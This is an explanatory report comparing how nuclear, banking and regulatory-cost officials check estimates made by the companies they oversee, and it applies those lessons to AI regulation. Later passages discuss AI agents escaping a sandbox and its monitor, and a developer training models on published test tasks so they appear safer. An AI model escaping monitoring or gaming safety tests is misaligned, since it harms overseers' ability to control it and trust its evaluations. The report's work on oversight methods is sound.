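WASH-1400 put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, give or take a factor of five. In its press release, the NRC said that someone living near a plant had a one in five billion chance each year of being killed by a reactor accident.

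### What the Lewis group found

Members of Congress had doubts about the study, especially its executive summary, and in 1977 the NRC asked Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to lead an outside review. His group of seven included past critics and defenders of the study as well as newcomers, and worked for about a year. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the use of event trees and fault trees sound and the study a substantial advance. They could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that its error margins were too narrow. They said a factor of five was too small but did not propose another figure.

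Lewis and colleagues' best example concerned control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they slide into the core. Rasmussen's team needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. If a single rod fails one time in 10,000 and the rods fail independently, the probability is 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred makes the other two rods fail as well, it is 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. The team multiplied these two figures and took the square root, getting 10⁻⁹. An ordinary average would have given about 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times higher. There was no evidence for preferring either method. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind", and criticised NRC staff for defending the calculation long after they should have given it up.

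They preferred a later estimate by NRC staff, which took only a short calculation but required knowing about a real failure. A test at a reactor in Germany had found that the shutdown system did not work, which was one failure in 659 reactor-years of experience. With monthly tests, such a fault would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average, so the chance that the system is broken when needed is about 1/659 × 2/52, or 6 × 10⁻⁵. This was four to five times the figure in WASH-1400.

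Critics had complained that the study fitted the wrong statistical curve to its data. Lewis and colleagues agreed that some of the fits were bad, but worked out that correcting them would change the results by a factor of two or three at most. They worried more about extrapolating from two reactors, which Rasmussen's team had examined in detail, to 98 others. Many of those lacked an automatic pump shut-off that cut the risk of one type of accident by a factor of ten. Lewis and colleagues also doubted the study's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error added almost nothing to the risk.

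Outsiders had sent more than 1,800 pages of comments on the draft, but Rasmussen's team had ignored or evaded some of the valid ones. The study was also so hard to follow that reviewers often couldn't trace a calculation from beginning to end.

In January 1979, the NRC's chairman sent Congress the agency's response (Hendrie 1979). The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. Staff had to look for past decisions that had relied on it and include the Lewis report with any copies of the study they sent out. They could still use the study's method to compare designs or rank possible accidents, but they needed adequate data to use it to state the absolute probability that a subsystem would fail.

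The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the industry, thought the study's numbers were most likely too pessimistic. In its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, it said they could be too optimistic by a factor of less than four. Ten weeks after Hendrie's letter, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The chance of a core melt in 659 reactor-years was about 3% if the study's figure was right, and about 12% if the risk was four times as high. One accident can't settle the question, but it makes the claim of pessimism harder to believe. The study's ranking of dangers was more useful than its estimate of the total risk. The accident began with a small leak of coolant that operators misread, and WASH-1400 had ranked small leaks and human error among the main dangers. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was giving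 them too little attention.

### How the NRC checks an operator's figure

In the early 1980s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used simplified event trees to judge how close real incidents had come to a serious accident. These grew into the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models, which calculate the risk of core damage at each plant. Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, builds them so that the NRC can check the operators' own models. Brookhaven and Sandia national laboratories also work on the NRC's risk methods. Operators' fees fund most of the NRC's budget, but the NRC chooses the laboratory and writes its instructions. When an AI developer hires its own auditor, the developer makes those decisions.

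Specialists called senior reactor analysts run the models in the NRC's regional offices. Most were experienced inspectors before they qualified, and the NRC trains them in probability, statistics and human error. They work to written standards, including a method called SPAR-H for estimating how often people make mistakes. The NRC (2015) grades an operator's failing by how much it raises the yearly chance of core damage. Red means an increase of more than 1 in 10,000, Yellow between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, White between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 100,000, and Green anything smaller. A worse grade brings more inspections. According to the NRC's inspection manual, a panel with four voting members reviews any proposed grade worse than Green and can call in the analysts.

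Engineers from other companies and consultancies review an operator's risk model against an industry standard, and the NRC accepts that peer review as evidence that the model is technically adequate. Its own staff can then concentrate on the assumptions that matter most to a decision instead of checking every line.

### The dropped stator at Arkansas Nuclear One

On 31 March 2013, workers at a plant in Arkansas were moving a 525-ton part of a generator, called a stator, when a temporary crane collapsed. The stator fell, killed one worker and damaged equipment that both of the plant's reactors needed. Entergy, the operator, had not load-tested the crane or noticed the flaws in a contractor's calculation for it. Neither reactor's core was damaged, but the NRC had to decide how likely it was that a few further failures would have led to core damage. The NRC's *Arkansas Nuclear One, Units 1 and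 2* (2014), the letter that settled the matter, contains both the NRC's and Entergy's figures.

The dispute over Unit 1 was mostly about whether staff could have restored outside power in time if the emergency generators had also failed. They would have had to do so before the cooling water dropped below the top of the core. The NRC first assumed that the water would take 96 hours to drop that far and that staff would need six days to restore power. Entergy calculated that the water would take 115 hours, and its staff had connected a temporary supply within about 106 hours. That would have been too late by the NRC's estimate but about nine hours early by Entergy's. The NRC accepted Entergy's estimate and agreed that staff could have restored power in time.

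Entergy estimated that workers would have had a 97% chance of making the connection. The NRC assumed 90%, because no procedure covered the connection and, in a real blackout, fewer people would have been available to make it, under more stress and in worse conditions.

| Estimate for Unit 1 | Chance of core damage | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| NRC's first estimate | 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ (1 in 2,600) | Red |
| After accepting 115 hours | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ (1 in 3,800) | Red |
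| After allowing a 90% chance of restoring power | 6 × 10⁻⁵ (1 in 17,000) | Yellow |
| Entergy's estimate | 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ (1 in 210,000) | White |

The grade would have been Yellow with either 90% or 97%. Using Entergy's 97% would cut the chance of failure from 10% to 3%. That could lower the NRC's estimate no further than 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, which is still Yellow. The rest of the gap between the two estimates must come from other differences in the analyses.

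For Unit 2, Entergy estimated 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ and the NRC 2.8 × 10⁻⁵. Entergy argued that Unit 2's operators would have used a spare generator because they didn't know its electrical connection was damaged. NRC staff replied that the plant's procedure required Unit 2's operators to coordinate with Unit 1's, who did know, and that they would probably have stopped to have the connection inspected. Making that objection required reading the procedure as well as the estimate. The NRC graded both findings Yellow. The letter's sign-off sheet lists thirteen officials, including at least two risk analysts.

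In a later case at the same plant, the NRC found unsealed openings through which a flood could reach safety equipment. Entergy estimated the added risk from outside floods at 7.99 × 10⁻⁷ a year, just inside Green, and calculated that the worst plausible flood would reach 353.8 feet above sea level, about two inches below the ground at the site. The NRC's *Arkansas Nuclear One, Units 1 and 2* (2015) neither accepts nor rejects that flood level. The agency considered the frequency of extreme floods too uncertain to calculate, so it graded the finding Yellow on qualitative grounds. Its inspectors had also checked the emergency measures that Entergy was counting on, and found that they were more complicated than Entergy had said or would not work.

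The NRC also revises its findings in the operator's favour. In 2022 a cracked fuel pipe disabled an emergency generator during a test at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina, and the NRC's preliminary grade was Yellow. The operator then used a new analysis of heat in the reactor to show that the generator would have run for about six hours in an accident before it failed. Those hours of cooling would have given staff more time to set up portable equipment. The NRC accepted the analysis and lowered the grade to White in *Virgil C. Summer Nuclear Station* (2023).

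### Gaps of up to 800 times

*Atomic Speedometers* (Lochbaum, 2015) compared the NRC's risk estimates with the operators' for Yellow and Red findings since 2000. The NRC's estimate was higher in all 12 comparisons, by factors ranging from two to nearly 800. Lochbaum, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry's safety record, concluded that the models are useless for decisions until they agree more closely.

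Lochbaum's sample can't show that the NRC's estimates are usually higher. When the NRC's own figure is low, the finding tends to be rated White or Green, which excludes it from the comparison. The conclusion is also too strong. In Arkansas, the gap led both sides to compare their assumptions one by one, and the NRC corrected two of its own. But a gap doesn't show which side is right, and three of the four largest gaps on his list concern floods, for which neither side has much data.

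### Errors that both models can share

The NRC's SPAR models are not fully independent of the operators' models, because the NRC benchmarks them against each other. This can catch mistakes in either but may also copy an operator's mistake into the NRC's version. Idaho National Laboratory reports that the NRC and EPRI have also worked together to settle the technical questions that most affect both kinds of model. If both sides use the same wrong failure rate for a pump, their results will agree and nobody will have a reason to check the rate. The Union of Concerned Scientists has complained of one such error, writing that risk assessments assume far fewer worker mistakes than plant experience shows.

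The NRC also gets much of its information from the companies it checks. Its guidance on grading findings stresses getting information from the operator early, and allows decisions with more uncertainty than the NRC would accept when licensing a plant. Even for its own study of the full range of accidents at one site, which it began in 2011, the NRC used information that the operator supplied voluntarily.

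For a long time, the government's models left out some kinds of accidents. In 2015 all SPAR models covered breakdowns inside a running plant, but the NRC was still developing the parts for fires, earthquakes and high winds. In 2023 fires accounted for most of the estimated risk at V.C. Summer in both the operator's model and the NRC's. This supports the doubt Lewis and colleagues raised in 1978 about WASH-1400, which had dismissed fire as negligible.

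The NRC has also lost staff, going from about 4,000 employees around 2010 to fewer than 3,000 a decade later. More left in 2025 after President Trump ordered the agency to reorganise and to license reactors faster. Idaho National Laboratory can maintain the models, but the NRC needs its own analysts to argue with an operator about what the plant's staff would do in a blackout.

### Drug trials and the conditions AI lacks

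The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) re-runs companies' analyses without a model of its own. A company seeking approval for a new drug submits each patient's trial data in a standard format, along with its own results. FDA statisticians repeat the main calculations and try others, for instance with different assumptions about patients who dropped out. These checks can find errors in the analysis but not false data, so the FDA also sends inspectors to trial sites. FDA managers don't always follow the statisticians' conclusions. In 2020 an FDA statistician concluded that Biogen's trials did not show that its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab worked, but the agency approved the drug the next year because of its effect on a protein in the brain.

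AI regulators can't yet copy the NRC, because AI lacks decades of failure data, stable designs and agreed methods. Nuclear plants regularly test their emergency generators and record how often they fail to start, so analysts can estimate the failure rate from those records. The monitors that watch AI agents have faced too few real escape attempts for analysts to do the same. Nuclear analysts can also test a whole risk model against a real accident. *When Model Meets Reality* (Ma, 2013) compares a SPAR model of what happens after core damage with the meltdowns at Fukushima.

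A reactor runs for decades with much the same equipment, so the NRC can keep one risk model of it and update it. AI developers replace their AI models within months, so a government risk model of a developer's safeguards could be out of date before anyone checked it.

Entergy's and the NRC's estimates for Unit 1 differed by a factor of 12, but both were estimates of the chance of core damage, and both organizations knew that the threshold between a White and a Yellow finding was 1 in 100,000. Reviewers of an AI safety case may have to define the harm themselves, as Barrett and colleagues did, and two estimates of AI risk may differ because they are estimates of different things.

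Lewis and colleagues recommended that fields with too little data still draw the trees to find out how accidents could develop, give upper and lower limits where possible, and state what nobody knows "without pressure to quantify" it. An official could use the developer's safety case to draw a tree on paper for an AI agent's escape, and then ask which branches the developer has tested.

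## Banks' internal risk models and their supervisors

Bank supervisors receive far more risk estimates than the NRC does, and they have no model of their own to check most of them against. A large bank may run more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters, and the results help determine how much capital it needs. Supervisors approve the models before banks use them for this. Because companies default on loans every year, researchers can compare the banks' estimates with actual defaults. In Germany, the estimates from approved models were too low, which saved the banks money.

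### From a default estimate to a capital requirement

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have at stake, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Under the first Basel accord, an international agreement of 1988, a bank needed €8 of capital for every €100 it lent to a company, however safe the company was. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let large banks use their own estimates of the probability that a borrower will default within a year. The supervisors' formula turns that estimate into a risk weight, and the bank must hold capital equal to 8% of the loan multiplied by that weight.

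Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, work through a typical case. For an unsecured loan of €100 million:

- A default probability of 0.49% gives a risk weight of about 73%, so the bank needs €5.85 million of capital.
- A default probability of 0.38% gives a risk weight of about 65%, so the bank needs €5.19 million.

A bank that reports a default probability of 0.38% instead of the true 0.49% can hold €660,000 less capital against this loan. The formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so the same understatement reduces required capital most when the true probability is already low.

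To get a model approved in Germany, a bank had to show that the model measured risk well and that the bank had used it internally for at least three years. The bank then had to validate the model every year and adjust it if its estimates didn't match actual defaults.

### The same German banks with and without the incentive

German supervisors couldn't examine every model at once, so for several years a bank could have some loans under approved models and others under models still awaiting approval. The bank estimated default probabilities for both groups, but the estimates affected its capital requirement only for loans under approved models. This let Behn and colleagues compare the two groups at 45 banks from 2008 to 2012, using central bank data on loans of at least €1.5 million.

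For loans under approved models, the banks predicted on average that 1.8% would default within a year, and 2.6% did. For loans whose models were still awaiting approval, they predicted 2.6%, and 2.2% defaulted. Among estimates for the same company in the same year, those that counted toward capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not. Banks with less capital to spare also reported lower estimates for the same company than better-capitalised banks did.

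The next table divides the loans under approved models into four groups of equal number, by the default probability the bank reported.

| Reported default probability | Actual defaults compared with the estimate | Capital per €100 of unsecured lending, from the estimate | Capital if the bank had used the actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 times as many | €1.90 | €6.10 |
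| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

The errors were largest where they saved the banks the most capital. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion in capital for the unsecured part of these loans, 76% more than they held.

This doesn't prove that anyone lied, and Behn and colleagues don't allege fraud. The bank that is most optimistic about a company may offer it the best terms and win its business, so banks can end up with risk estimates that are too low without anyone intending it. But the banks charged an average of 8.8% interest on loans under approved models and 7.9% on the others, and they are unlikely to have charged more for loans they believed were safer. The researchers had to reconstruct these rates and could do so for only a small share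 of the loans.

The supervisors had approved these models, which were better than the models still awaiting approval at telling risky borrowers from safe ones but set the overall level of risk too low. The bias came mostly from loans the banks made after the reform. Estimates for existing loans didn't fall when supervisors approved a model, so a supervisor looking for a sudden drop would have found none, and supervisors also didn't see the interest rates on the loans.

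Supervisors also assessed one model at a time, which makes a bias of this size hard to detect. Suppose a model predicts that 1.8% of 500 loans will default, but the true rate is 2.6%. The supervisor expects nine defaults and sees 13. Even if the model were correct, 13 or more loans would default about one time in eight by chance, so the supervisor has no good reason to reject it. With the same bias across 50,000 loans, the supervisor would expect 900 defaults and see 1,300, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. The researchers could see the bias because they had pooled the banks' data.

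In 2017 the European Central Bank began re-examining banks' models, with more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff. The AI Office has fewer people in its two main units. Behn and colleagues doubt that more supervisors, or models written by supervisors, would solve the problem, because banks would adapt to whatever rule set their capital requirements.

### Fifteen banks and the same American loans

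Several banks often share one large loan, and in the United States the biggest banks each report their own default probability for the borrower. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared 15 banks' reports on 14,870 such loans between 2010 and 2013. For each loan, they measured how far each bank's estimate was from the median estimate. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above it.

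Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. The gap between a low-capital and a high-capital bank's estimates could reach one percentage point of default probability, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by a third. The link between capital and reported risk was stronger for private companies, where there is less public information to check a bank's estimates against. The low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the variation in the interest rates they charged, which suggests that these banks had left out things they knew about the borrower.

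The median isn't necessarily right, so this comparison shows which banks are optimistic relative to the others but not whether they are all too optimistic. Some of the banks were still in a trial period and not yet approved to use their models to calculate capital requirements. Banks can also disagree in good faith. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) also found large differences among nine American banks, but only a few were consistently high or low. The evidence of bias is that the low estimates tend to come from the banks that gain most from them.

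### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, bets on whether companies will repay their debts. Its London office made trades so large that other traders called whoever was behind them the London Whale. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reconstructs what the bank told its main supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC).

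The bank limited the portfolio's value-at-risk, an estimate of the most it could lose on all but the worst trading days. In January 2012 the portfolio exceeded the limit for four days. Analysts at the unit that ran the portfolio argued that the existing model overstated the risk, and the bank hurriedly adopted a new one late that month. Reported risk immediately fell by 50%, which brought the portfolio back within its limit and allowed the traders to take more risk. Over the first quarter the portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion, measured by the face value of the contracts.

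The bank later found that the new model relied on manual data entry and contained formula and calculation errors. It went back to the old model on 10 May. In February, another of the bank's measures had projected that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, but staff dismissed the projection as "garbage".

The OCC did not approve the new model, though the bank should have asked it to. The bank did tell the OCC, in routine notices in January, that a new model would sharply lower the portfolio's reported risk. The OCC didn't ask why the bank had changed the model or how risk could halve overnight. Between January and April, the bank's unit breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times. The bank disclosed breaches to the OCC in regular reports as they happened, but the investigators found no evidence that anyone there had analysed them or asked about the trades behind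 them.

JPMorgan also misled the OCC. It said in January that it planned to shrink the portfolio, and in February and March it left key performance data out of its standard reports. The OCC didn't notice the data were missing until the press exposed the trades in April. At the Senate hearing, officials said they had focused on parts of the bank they considered riskier, according to Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going*. One official agreed that the new risk measurements should have been a warning sign.

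An official could have caught this without knowing how to value a derivative. The trades had not become half as risky in a day, so the lower figure had to come from the model. The official could have asked for both models' results on the same trades and an explanation of the difference. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recommended that regulators investigate models that substantially lower risk estimates. Officials could ask AI developers for the same comparison whenever a new test or method reduces a risk estimate.

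### Comparing banks on the same portfolio

A supervisor who can't judge a bank's model on its own can still see when its results differ from those of other banks' models. The European Banking Authority (EBA) compares these results every year. For market risk, banks calculate the risk of the same hypothetical portfolio, so differences in their results come from the models rather than from what each bank owns. For credit risk, the EBA compares the estimates banks report for their loans. The EBA says the purpose is to identify "undue variability", and supervisors can then focus on the outliers.

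The comparisons continue, and EBA (2026) reports that banks' estimates of default probability have come closer together in recent years, while estimates of how much a bank loses after a default show no clear trend. Some of the remaining variation has legitimate causes, such as differences in collateral or in the safety margins banks add. Many models still need major changes, which take time to make and approve.

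Convergence among banks' estimates is an improvement only if the estimates also become more accurate. Plosser and Santos warn that a bank might report what it expects the others to report. If all 45 German banks had underestimated defaults by the same proportion, supervisors could have found the error only by checking the estimates against actual defaults, because comparing the banks with one another would not have revealed it.

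### A floor under the model's result

Basel III, the current accord, adds an output floor. A bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard rules would give, however low the risk its own models estimate. A supervisor can enforce this without understanding the models.

On the German figures, the floor would limit the worst underestimates of risk but leave moderate ones alone. If the standard rules require €8 of capital per €100 lent, the floor is €5.80. A bank that lent only to the group it considered safest would have to raise its capital from €1.90 to €5.80, close to the €6.10 that actual defaults warranted. But the floor applies to the bank's total, so it would change nothing for a bank that lent equally to all four groups. That bank would already hold an average of €6.50, although actual defaults warranted €9.40.

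Nearly all members of the Basel Committee have adopted the floor, according to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026). Mondaq's *Splintering of the international capital framework* reports that the EU began phasing it in during 2025 but won't apply it fully until 2032. Britain starts in January 2027. American regulators proposed in March 2026 to omit a general floor, but also to stop large banks from using their own models for most credit risk. That is a more drastic answer to the same problem, and CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that it gives Europe no precedent for weakening its floor.

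European banks still want relief from Basel III. They say full implementation could raise capital requirements by 10% to 15% at some institutions, according to Eurofi's *Global and EU implementation of Basel III*, and they worry about competing with American banks that face looser rules. CEPS replies that the effect on the sector as a whole is small and that there is no evidence that capital requirements have limited lending in the euro area. A fairer complaint is that a bank whose loans really are very safe must hold the same capital as a bank that only claims its loans are safe.

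### The Federal Reserve's own models

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, calculates some of the risk itself. Every year it designs a hypothetical severe recession and uses its own models to project how much each large bank would lose. The projected losses help set the bank's capital requirement, so the bank can't lower the requirement by submitting a more optimistic estimate. This remedy demands the most skill of the three, because the Fed needs people who can build the models and defend them.

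Banks object that they couldn't see how the Fed's stress test models worked. Industry groups sued in December 2024, and according to a statement quoted in Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*, flawed and secret models caused unnecessary swings in capital requirements. In October 2025 the Fed's board voted 6–1 to seek comment on publishing the models, according to GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models*. The Fed mostly kept the 2025 models for the 2026 test, and Bloomberg's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026) reports that it froze the capital buffers based on the test until 2027 so that it could correct any deficiencies first.

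Publishing a supervisor's models lets outsiders critique them, which should improve them. But banks have a reason to report only the errors that make them look riskier than they are. Volkova reports in *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models* that critics also fear banks will "game the result". A bank that knows how the Fed's models work can buy assets whose risk they underestimate.

### Several AI developers and one risk

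AI officials could adopt the shared test portfolio sooner than the other two remedies. They could write one fictional case that describes an AI agent, its sandbox, its monitor and the test records, and ask every developer to estimate the yearly chance that the agent escapes. Suppose four developers answer between 1 in 300 and 1 in 1,000, and a fifth says 1 in 10,000. The officials could then compare the fifth developer's reasoning with that of the other four. If those four adjusted the monitor's miss rate for an agent that had already got past the sandbox, and the fifth didn't, the officials can ask it why.

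The AI Office could do this with the roughly 10 companies it has questioned about safety. With so few, one careless answer can distort the comparison, and all of them may overlook the same problem. A developer might also assess the fictional case carefully but be optimistic about its own model. Officials would therefore also need something like the German default records. Catastrophes are too rare to provide them, but lesser events may be common enough. A developer could predict how many unauthorised actions its agents will take per 1,000 runs over the next six months, and officials could compare the prediction with the logs.

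An output floor is harder to copy, because AI has no standard method for calculating the risk that a developer's own figure could be compared with. Basel III also sets minimum values for some of the numbers that go into banks' models, and that idea would transfer more easily. Officials could refuse to accept a failure rate below 0.1 for any safeguard that the developer had not tested under the conditions in which it would be needed. The invented estimate of 1 in 10,000 would become

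0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000 a year.

The minimum would be somewhat arbitrary, and the result could still be too low. But the minimum would give the developer a reason to test the monitor after a breakout, since only such a test could justify a better figure.

Officials who can't build their own models of AI risk could still borrow the Fed's practice of choosing the scenario. They might ask every developer what would happen if its monitor stopped working for two days while agents were running inside the company. They could safely publish that question, but they should keep any tasks for testing AI models secret, because a developer could train a model on published tasks and make it look safer than it is.

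## Industry cost estimates and the officials who check them

Companies facing a new rule gain when its cost is overestimated, just as banks gained when risk was underestimated. Officials usually have to judge these cost estimates without seeing the companies' accounts.

### How a cost-benefit study reaches its total

The cost side of such a study is mostly multiplication. For each year, the author calculates

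number of products × share the rule covers × cost per product × share of that cost the rule adds

and then discounts the yearly results and adds them up. The last factor comes from the baseline: if companies would do 40% of the required work anyway, it is 60%.

Officials can settle some of these inputs themselves. They write the definition that determines which products the rule covers, and governments normally set their own discount rate. Companies know most of the rest, including how many hours the work takes, what they pay the people who do it, how much testing they already do, and whether they would drop a product rather than comply. An official can compare their answers with published wages or the cost of similar rules, but a company can always reply that its own case is different.

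### The €31 billion claim about the AI Act

Before proposing the AI Act in April 2021, the European Commission commissioned a study of its costs from the think tank CEPS and two consultancies. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, started from one hypothetical AI product that cost €170,000 to develop. They estimated that meeting the Act's five main requirements, such as human oversight and record-keeping, would cost €29,277 a year, or about 17% of the development cost. They estimated the number of products by dividing forecasts of AI investment by €170,000.

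That July, Mueller's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) claimed that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, which Haataja and Bryson's *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* describes as a "high-profile US lobbyist". CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), the study team's reply that September, said that Mueller had probably multiplied the study's 17% figure by all the AI investment the team had forecast for 2021 to 2025.

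The study's tables support that explanation. Under the higher of its two forecasts, AI investment in the EU over those five years adds up to €182 billion, and 17.22% of that is €31.3 billion. The table below adds up the study's yearly figures under different assumptions.

| Assumptions | EU total, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|
| The Act covers every AI product, and companies do none of the required work already | €31.3 billion |
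| It covers every product, minus work companies would do anyway | €24.2 billion |
| It covers 10% of products, and companies do none of the work already | €3.1 billion |
| It covers 10%, minus work companies would do anyway | €2.4 billion |
| The same, with the lower investment forecast | €1.0 billion |
| It covers 10%, minus existing work, with the higher forecast and the cost of certification | €4.4 billion |

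None of these totals is discounted, but a 3% annual discount rate over the five years would reduce the €31.3 billion by only about a tenth.

The share of products covered accounts for most of the gap, since it alone changes the total tenfold. It was also the easiest assumption to check. The draft Act applied its main requirements to listed "high-risk" uses, such as software that assesses students, and the Commission expected these to make up 5% to 15% of AI systems. Mueller himself wrote that about 35% of the economy was in high-risk sectors. CEPS objected that the Act covers particular uses within a sector, not the whole sector. But even Mueller's 35% would have cut the estimate from €31 billion to €11 billion, so an official could have found the problem by reading his paper and the study and doing simple arithmetic.

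Mueller defended his figures in an article reposted as ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). He said the debate depended on what fraction of AI systems would be high-risk, and that he had included the cost of a quality management system, the documented procedures a company uses to control how it develops its products. Commission staff answered that including this cost would be misleading because most companies making AI systems already have a quality management system. The cost can't explain the €31 billion anyway, because the study's figures reach that total without it.

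Mueller's other well-known number comes from the press release *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, where he wrote that a typical small or mid-sized enterprise deploying a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000. CEPS thought he had added two of its figures together and said that its original numbers were different. But Renda and colleagues give almost the same figure. They put the first-year cost for a company of 100 people with no quality management system at €264,400 to €401,450. Mueller applied the top of this range, which was for badly prepared companies, to a typical one. He also applied it to companies that deploy AI, although the draft Act required only companies that provide AI to have a quality management system.

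### Weak points in the original study

CEPS was right that Mueller had misused the study, but the study's own total may not be reliable. Renda and colleagues called their work "only a tentative exercise". They assumed the 10% coverage and wrote that the real proportion was unknown.

Their deduction for work that companies would do anyway was also partly a guess. They ranked industries by how intensively each used data, assumed the best-prepared industry would avoid half the cost, and scaled the others accordingly. They also assumed the other industries would catch up over time, which brought the average saving to 36% by 2025. Companies' own records of what they already tested and documented would have been better evidence.

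The study valued staff time at €32 an hour, which most of the experts at one of its workshops thought too low for AI specialists. Doubling that rate, including for the extra staff a company would hire, raises the yearly cost per product from €29,277 to about €53,000, and the €2.4 billion total to about €4.4 billion before certification. The estimates for quality management systems came mainly from one expert on health software at Philips, though six of the 11 workshop respondents considered his numbers the most realistic. The study also left out the cost of outside lawyers and consultants.

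Another possible error is harder to spot. Renda and colleagues describe the €29,277 as an annual cost, but they multiply it by the number of products each year's investment would fund. If a product stays in use for four years and the cost recurs every year, their total leaves out three years of costs for that product.

These faults mostly make the study's €2.4 billion estimate too low, while the faults in Mueller's paper made his too high. An official who had only checked the study against Mueller's paper would have caught the larger error, but might then have trusted the €2.4 billion figure too much.

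### The same numbers in 2025 and 2026

Five years later, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE was still using the 2021 study to argue against parts of the Act. Its *The Executive Brief* (2025) gives the annual cost of complying with the AI Act as €3.3 billion, assuming that the Act covers 10% of AI products. In the study, that figure is the upper estimate for the whole world in 2025. The study's estimate for the EU is €347 million to €726 million, or about €1.5 billion at most with certification.

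In March 2026, while the EU was negotiating a package of changes known as the AI omnibus, DIGITALEUROPE and dozens of other associations wrote to legislators asking for a delay and lighter rules for industrial products. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) cites "the Commission's own analysis" for the estimate that a small or mid-sized company would face initial costs of up to €319,000, then up to €150,000 a year.

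The €319,000 is the top of the study's range for a company of 50 people that has no quality management system and brings one product to market. That figure already includes the first year's running costs. For a company of the same size that has such a system, the range is €159,000 to €202,000. That range probably fits many of the companies in the letter better, since the letter mainly argues that makers of machinery and medical devices already comply with strict product safety rules. The study estimates that maintaining a quality management system costs €71,400 a year, less than half of €150,000, and the letter's footnotes give no source for the higher figure.

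The letter also cites an estimate of €600,000 from a study for the German AI Association. The notes to *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026) break this down into €300,000 in annual operating costs, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for personnel. At least half of it therefore recurs every year, yet Bonefeld-Dahl, who heads DIGITALEUROPE, calls it an initial cost and adds another €150,000 a year. Her article also revives the €31 billion figure in its headline and the 20% fall in investment in its text, without a source for either.

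By then, the five years covered by Mueller's estimate had ended, and the industry was still asking legislators to postpone the high-risk requirements. Companies may have spent money preparing for the requirements, but they had not yet had to comply.

The Commission doesn't appear to have published a check of the 2026 figures like the one CEPS wrote in 2021. The industry did get a delay when the omnibus took effect in July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. Legislators had other reasons for the delay, including missing technical standards, so it doesn't show that they believed the cost figures.

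### Forecast costs and actual costs

The best-known comparison of forecast and actual costs is *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), by Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson. They collected 28 environmental and workplace safety rules with cost estimates from both before and after the rules took effect. They generally counted a forecast as accurate if it was within 25% of the later estimate. Forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for three. If errors in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 80 times.

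These were mostly government forecasts, so they don't directly show that industry exaggerates, though agencies get much of their cost data from industry. Harrington and colleagues also found several causes other than bias. Some rules cost less than forecast because companies did not fully comply or the baseline was wrong, so the rules reduced pollution less than expected and probably had smaller benefits too. Forecasts of the cost per unit of pollution avoided were often close. But they were consistently too high for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, partly because companies found cheaper methods that nobody had anticipated.

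The way officials collect comments can also inflate cost estimates. Companies complain when an agency's draft puts their costs too low, but have little reason to correct an estimate that is too high. This can bias the final estimate upward even if the first draft was equally likely to be too high or too low and every comment was true.

Later work found a weaker pattern. In 2005 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviewed 47 federal rules and found that agencies had overestimated costs for 34% and underestimated them for 26%. With so few rules, that difference could easily be chance. The agencies had overestimated benefits for 40% of the rules and underestimated them for only 2%, so the OMB's results give more reason to doubt benefit forecasts than cost forecasts. Harrington reviewed a larger set of rules in 2006 and found that estimates of both costs and benefits tended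 to be too high, with no clear bias in the ratio between them.

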